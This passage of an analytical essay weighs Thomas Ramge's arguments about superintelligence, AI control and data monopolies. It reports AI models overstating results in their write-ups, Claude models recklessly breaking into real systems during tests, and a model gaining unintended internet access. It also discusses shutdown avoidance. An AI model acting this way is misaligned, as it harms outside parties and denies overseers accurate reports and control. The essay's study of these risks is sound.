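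Money and electricity will limit this growth at some point, but there is no reason that point should be below human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski thinks the fear of superintelligence is silly, but he sets out the case for that fear fairly in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). The case requires that much smaller and faster hardware be possible in principle, which a slowdown in Moore's law does not refute. Ramge's limit could delay superintelligence, but it is no reason to think it impossible.

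The English edition also seems to appeal to the brain's complexity. In Sutherland's paraphrase, the best minds in AI cannot imagine even the first steps towards a machine as complex as the brain, which has 86 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand connections.

Machine intelligence need not copy the brain, since Ramge's own account of weak AI lets a machine work quite differently from a person. According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition adds that developers have given up trying to reproduce the brain. Even the Kitty Hawk comparison counts against the argument from the brain's complexity, since the Wrights' aeroplane flew without copying the way birds flap their wings. That argument is a better objection to Kurzweil, who expected engineers to reach human-level AI partly by reverse-engineering the brain. Bostrom treated copying a brain as only one of several possible routes.

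### Known problems and new ones

The 2024 edition argues that computers solve known problems but do not identify new ones. According to Zweiffel's summary, they recognise patterns in large streams of data but have nothing to guide them where there are no data. Ramge kept to this view in a later interview, Sleek's *Artificial Intelligence as a Creativity Engine*, where he said that for "ideas in data-free spaces" AI remains a sparring partner for people, not a replacement.

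Mathematical results tested this in 2026. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices can be done in about *n*^2.25 steps but no fewer, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

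People had posed all of these problems, so Ramge's defenders can say that the machines solved known ones. His claim about missing data is harder to defend, because no data stream contained the proofs. Many researchers had expected the exponent for matrices to be 2, so a program that merely repeated the patterns in their papers would have given the wrong answer.

A machine that solves many problems has not shown that it can choose which problems are worth solving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

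The best evidence for Ramge's position is Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported similar findings in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

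In Bostrom's terms, these models still add little optimisation power of their own where a new idea is needed. This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it is not quite Ramge's reason, because "find a better way to train this model" is a known problem whose solutions can be scored. The models failed because the problem is hard, and the mathematics shows how quickly hard problems can become solvable. A takeover would not require a machine to discover new problems either, since getting money, computers and influence is a very old problem.

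### Gödel's theorem

Zweiffel reports that Ramge also asks whether digital systems can examine rules and themselves the way a critical human can. The 2024 edition argues that a system that checks itself is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine can check proofs from it, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it. He also showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

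This does limit one kind of self-improving machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will never derive a falsehood. If the new version uses the same axioms, the old one would have to prove from those axioms that they are consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). It is an obstacle for anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee that a machine will stay trustworthy through many rewritings.

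But a machine can improve without a guarantee. A program can train two versions of itself, test both on the same thousand tasks and keep the better one. Ramge's horse-recognising network improves without proving anything, as did the human brain through evolution. Gödel's result is also not a limit specific to machines. Most logicians reject the argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human minds escape it, and people learn from their mistakes whether or not they can prove their own consistency.

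In a review of the AI researcher François Chollet's essay against the intelligence explosion, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that it came nowhere near his field's standard for showing that something is impossible. He found Kurzweil's near-certainty just as unwarranted. Ramge's use of Gödel deserves the same complaint as Chollet's essay. If anything, Gödel's theorem favours Bostrom, because it leaves self-improvement possible and makes its safety harder to certify.

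### Machines without intentions

Ramge's remaining reason, which Zweiffel endorsed, is that AI has no intentions of its own, so any danger comes from human carelessness. The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg expressed a similar view in September 2026, in hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Current AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"). He argues that machines cannot develop real autonomy without roots in a physical and social world.

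He may be right, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that kind of autonomy. The paperclip machine has only the goal its makers gave it, and the danger comes from how it pursues that goal.

In 2026 this was no longer purely hypothetical. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, or contrary to what the developers wanted. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also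 entered real companies' systems during tests.

Ramge's explanation partly explains the break-ins, since people set the tasks and made the configuration error, which is the sort of carelessness he had in mind. But nobody asked the models to attack strangers, and a conscientious human tester who saw signs that the target was real would have stopped to check. Human error and machine behaviour caused the break-ins together, so it makes little sense to treat human stupidity and AI as rival dangers. Still, a model that carries out its assigned task in the wrong place is very different from one that seeks power.

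### The off switch

In the 2019 interview Ramge added that people might at some point have to build switch-off mechanisms, just as nuclear power plants need safety features. Wilks (2019) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but thought that people should still feel greatly humbled.

Ramge's "certain point" came seven years later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

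Ramge deserves credit for this remark. The pause also supports his calm, because people noticed a problem, stopped the work and resumed it under stricter rules. But the comparison with a power plant is limited, because a reactor cannot plan around its control rods, and Bostrom worries that a capable system would have reason to avoid interruption, whatever its goal. The 35 seconds also begin only when the order is given, so a shutdown works only if someone notices the problem in time and the model is still running on computers that the company controls.

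### What Ramge has said since ChatGPT

Ramge has said little in public about a machine takeover since 2023. In *Wie sieht eine gute Zukunft mit KI aus?* ("What does a good future with AI look like?"), a paper for the Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, Ramge (2024) writes that the dangers of AI are great and that the wide discussion of them is justified. He deliberately covers only the opportunities, however, because he considers the current level of scepticism very unhealthy. In a survey of about 5,000 Germans for the paper, 63% did not expect AI to improve their lives and 23% did.

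Ramge argues that pessimism fulfils itself, since a society that does not trust itself to use a technology well probably won't. This is sensible advice for schools and hospitals, where a useful tool does no good if nobody uses it. But a warning about loss of control can prevent the disaster it predicts if people act on it. His imagined Germany of 2030 does keep one firm limit, that no system decides alone about anyone's benefits, asylum or prison sentence.

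Ramge has remained interested in the question. As host of a podcast for SPRIND, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, he discussed with the physicist Johannes Otterbach whether and when superintelligence will come (*#85 Johannes Otterbach*). In the interview with Sleek, he still calls AI a tool and not an opponent. He mentions chess, where teams of people and computers long outperformed computers alone. This is a poor example, because a human partner now adds practically nothing to the best chess programs.

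Ramge's conclusion has so far held up better than his reasons for it. No machine has seized power, and he never told readers to ignore the question of control, which he said in 2019 would be "increasingly important". In 2018 he wrote that society should examine and control the long-term consequences while the technology develops, rather than put up with them afterwards, as it had with the combustion engine. OpenAI did what he had advised against, cutting its frontier training off from the live internet only after a model had got further than it should have.

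## Data monopolies and surveillance

Ramge has always worried more about people misusing AI than about the machines themselves. In an interview with The Experiment, he warned of "humans using AI to manipulate and oppress other humans", which he called a challenge "for here and today". According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition adds that spectacular forecasts about superintelligence hide a more real problem, the monopolisation of data.

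### From feedback to monopoly

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the English edition on the technology site Engadget, Ramge writes that learning systems need feedback, which every use can supply. When Google suggests a search term, it learns from whether the user accepts the suggestion or types something else. The extra data improve the product, which draws more users, who supply more data. Newcomers then have a chance "only in exceptional cases", and without new laws, Ramge argues, the process leads "almost inexorably to data monopolies".

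Ramge compares this feedback effect with economies of scale, which made each Model T cheaper as Ford built more of them, and with network effects, which make WhatsApp more useful as more friends join. His co-author Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet regulation at Oxford, argues in *Regulating the Feedback Effect* (2020) that it is more dangerous than either. In his view, a company with economies of scale or network effects could still lose to a competitor with a better idea, as Yahoo lost to Google and MySpace to Facebook. But if improvements come from data, the biggest company also gets most of the improvements, and start-ups lose the one advantage that let them beat much larger companies.

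In an invented example, two search services, Big and Small, handle 9 million and 1 million searches a day, and each needs 1,000 clicks on a query to learn which result people want. One search in a thousand is about tomorrow's weather. Big collects its 1,000 clicks in under three hours and Small in a day, after which both answer well and more clicks barely help. But one search in a million is about the fault code of an old boiler. Big gets nine of these a day and needs less than four months, while Small gets one a day and needs almost three years.

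Now suppose bad answers drive 5% of Small's remaining users to Big every month. After a year, Small would have about 540,000 searches a day and would need five years at that rate to learn about the boiler. A newcomer with 10,000 searches a day would need 274 years.

The feedback effect matters most for rare queries, and search engines get many of them. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, the American judge Amit Mehta cited an analysis of 3.7 million different queries. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Microsoft's Bing.

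"Almost inexorably" still goes too far, even for Google. According to the ruling, Google protected its position with contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and paid more than $26 billion for such defaults in 2021. The contracts did bring in more data, but Google would hardly have needed to spend so much if its data alone had kept rivals out.

### Companies that started without the data

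If Ramge's argument held for AI in general, a company like Google, Facebook or Amazon should have built the first chatbot used worldwide. Google had the most feedback data, and its researchers had published the network design behind today's language models in 2017. But OpenAI built it, without a search engine, social network or online shop, and had trained its early models mostly on web pages and books. In the invented example, a language model trained on enough boiler manuals can explain the fault code without any data on what users clicked.

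Ramge could reply that the feedback effect begins once a chatbot has users. OpenAI does learn from conversations with ChatGPT, but this did not stop Anthropic from competing, though Anthropic was founded only in 2021, by former OpenAI employees, and long had far fewer consumers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's model 65 points on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). The same month it gave 44 to a version of Meta's Muse Wonder that is less capable than the Full version. More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day, so Meta would be well ahead if consumer data decided which company had the better model.

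Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, are a further problem for the argument. The best of them are only some months behind the best closed models, so a start-up can begin with a very good model before it has any users. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models.

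Some of this catching up may depend on the leaders' own models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one American official considered this the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Google can keep its click records private, but a company that sells a chatbot's answers has difficulty keeping a monopoly on the knowledge in them. The supply of free models is less secure, because their makers can stop releasing them. Alibaba, for example, withheld the weights of its Qwen4-Max in November.

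Ramge also expected data to favour China. He said in 2019 that China was already an AI superpower thanks to massive investment and the "humongous amounts of data" its users generate, and the 2024 edition, in Zweiffel's summary, compares the value of this data to Saudi Arabia's oil. This was mostly wrong for language models, since neither Moonshot nor its rival DeepSeek grew out of a mass-market app. He was closer to the truth about face recognition, although the data that helped firms there came from police cameras rather than customers. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese firms whose government contracts gave them more surveillance video went on to write more commercial software than firms whose contracts gave them less.

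### Chips and cloud companies

In *Access Rules* (2022), Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger argued that data was the scarce resource because everything else had become easy to get. *Opening the Gates*, in the Georgetown Public Policy Review, summarises their reasoning that cloud services and Moore's law had made computing affordable and that academics had published many of the important algorithms. Mayer-Schönberger had written in 2020 that data start-ups no longer needed huge server farms.

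This was reasonable for an app that recommends songs, but it is wrong for a company that wants to train a leading language model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $140 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments and serving customers.

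Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent progress. This contradicts Mayer-Schönberger's fear that data would replace ideas as the source of innovation. But researchers need computers to find out which ideas work, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Someone working in a garage can still come up with an idea but doesn't have the computing power to test it at full scale.

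The old giants therefore kept much of their power through their computing capacity. OpenAI grew using Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic depends heavily on those of Amazon and Google, which are also among its investors. Mayer-Schönberger (2025) now says that AI takes massive processing power as well as data, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon dominate AI computing capacity. He still recommends data access as the most promising remedy, but sharing search records would not give anyone more processing power. Ramge was right to expect concentration, but in this part of the industry the cause is mainly the old one, economies of scale.

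### The duty to share data

Ramge developed his remedy with Mayer-Schönberger in *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018). *A Big Choice for Big Tech*, which they published the same year, proposed that any company with a market share above a threshold such as 10% should let competitors use part of the data it collects, and that this part should grow with its market share. The company would remove names and other identifiers and select the records at random, so that it could not hand over only useless ones. Even Amazon could demand data from a rival above the threshold, but it would gain less than a smaller company would, because each additional record improves a learning system less than the one before.

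They preferred this to breaking companies up. If a court split Google into several small Googles, each would have less data to learn from, and one of them would probably grow to dominate again. They also hoped that competitors trained on different random samples would make different mistakes, whereas an error in a system that everybody uses affects everybody. By 2023 Ramge was less strict, saying on bpb's podcast that the state must either break up monopolies or open their data to others, and that the market would do the rest.

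The European Union has gone furthest towards this. Since 7 March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required Google to share anonymised data on searches and clicks with rival search engines. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google at first released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months, which removed more than 90% of distinct queries. The records were on average four and a half months old when they arrived, and almost nobody bought them.

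On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals on better terms. Rivals will get daily records with more precise locations, for five years instead of three, at a price based on Google's costs. Chatbots with a search function also qualify for the data, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. Sharing must begin by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), so it is too early to know whether it will produce a serious competitor.

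In the United States, Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on user behavior, but let it keep the Chrome browser. A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising business in September 2026. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges found Google guilty but left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which had supported the government in both cases.

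The court order on Google search may still change. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google has appealed too, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* says that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

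These measures cover one company's search engine, while Ramge wanted a rule for every large data collector. Timcke (2025) objects in a review that *Access Rules* relies too much on political will and neglects regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. The European case partly supports him, since it took more than two years to settle what an existing duty meant. But the Commission then rejected Google's position on anonymisation, price and chatbots, which a captured regulator would not have done.

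Privacy is a harder problem for the remedy. Google's Kent Walker told AP that Europeans' private searches "would be exposed to unfamiliar companies". He has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Unusual searches identify people, and they are also the ones a small competitor most needs. The Commission's answer is several layers of anonymisation. According to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA*, Google may also first assess whether a recipient poses a security or data-protection risk. Some danger will remain, but it seems worth accepting for the sake of competition in a market that one company has held for twenty years.

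### Social credit and surveillance in China

Ramge pointed out in 2019 that governments can restrain companies through regulation, but "of course, that doesn't work the other way around". According to Zweiffel, his main example of state control in the 2024 edition is the Chinese "points system", which most Chinese people accept because it offers considerable benefits as well as penalties.

The name is misleading, because China has no national score for its citizens. In *China's Social Credit Score – Untangling Myth from Reality* (2022), Vincent Brussee of the Berlin think tank MERICS describes a patchwork of records and blacklists, largely about companies, that different authorities keep. People on the best-known list, who have not obeyed a court order to pay, cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Some cities tried scoring residents. In Rongcheng, they began with 1,000 points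 and gained or lost points for good or bad conduct. Little of this needs AI, since officials can keep a blacklist in a spreadsheet.

Ramge is right about public approval. Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users for *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019). Of these, 80% approved of social credit and 1% disapproved. Richer, better-educated and urban people approved most, mainly because they expected benefits and more honest business. But only 7% knew they were part of a local government scheme, and people in a dictatorship may hesitate to criticise the state in a survey.

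Much of this approval seems to depend on people not having heard about the system's potential for repression. In a later experiment, Xu, Kostka and Cao told some of 750 Chinese students about that potential, and support fell significantly (*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, 2022). Telling students that the system kept order did not raise support. Zweiffel attributes the approval to Chinese myth and Taoism, which he says treat chaos, or Hundun, as evil. This is much less convincing, because in the best-known Taoist story about Hundun, he is a generous host whose guests kill him by trying to improve him.

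Other evidence from China better supports Ramge's fear of autocrats using AI. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the Xinjiang region. The system behind it combined data from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits, and flagged people for police to investigate for reasons such as using too much electricity. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that repression and technical progress helped each other in China. Local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and later protests were then smaller or rarer than otherwise expected. The firms that sold the technology also became more innovative.

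### Democracies and nanny tech

Ramge warned in 2019 that populist movements could use technology to drag democracies down a "slippery slope towards autocracy", and he saw citizens and strong constitutional institutions as the only protection. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm a state can do without any such movement. The tax authority used a self-learning program that treated nationality as a risk factor when it picked out claims for checking, and officials wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. The institutions eventually worked as Ramge hoped, when journalists, members of parliament and lawyers exposed the affair and the government resigned in January 2021, but by then families had lost their savings and homes.

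Ramge has become more relaxed about manipulation. He said on bpb's podcast that people quickly learn not to believe deepfakes, so their effect wears off. He may be right, but Chesney and Citron pointed out in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that once the public expects forgeries, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

Ramge called the EU's General Data Protection Regulation "far from perfect or comprehensive" but a first step. That is about right, since the law gives people rights over their data but relies on them to exercise those rights. Mayer-Schönberger is harsher, saying that the law routinely fails to counter the concentration of data because few people bother to do so. The EU later took a firmer step with its AI Act, which has banned harmful social scoring since February 2025 and restricts police use of live face recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes.

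In the 2024 edition, Ramge calls the softer form of control "nanny tech." Zweiffel explains it using the example of people who always have their smartphones with them and entrust them with important questions about their lives. They do so voluntarily, so nanny tech is an odd thing to group with a police database. But the idea remains relevant. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified about half of all messages as requests for information or advice, and a chatbot can steer someone far more subtly than a list of search results can.

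Ramge connects this to competition. He and Mayer-Schönberger wrote in 2018 that digital assistants mostly served the companies that ran them, and they wanted independent ones that would represent the customer. Open-weight models have made such assistants possible without any data-sharing law, because people can run a modest model on their own computer, where no company sees their questions. Few people do, since the big companies' assistants are better and easier to use.
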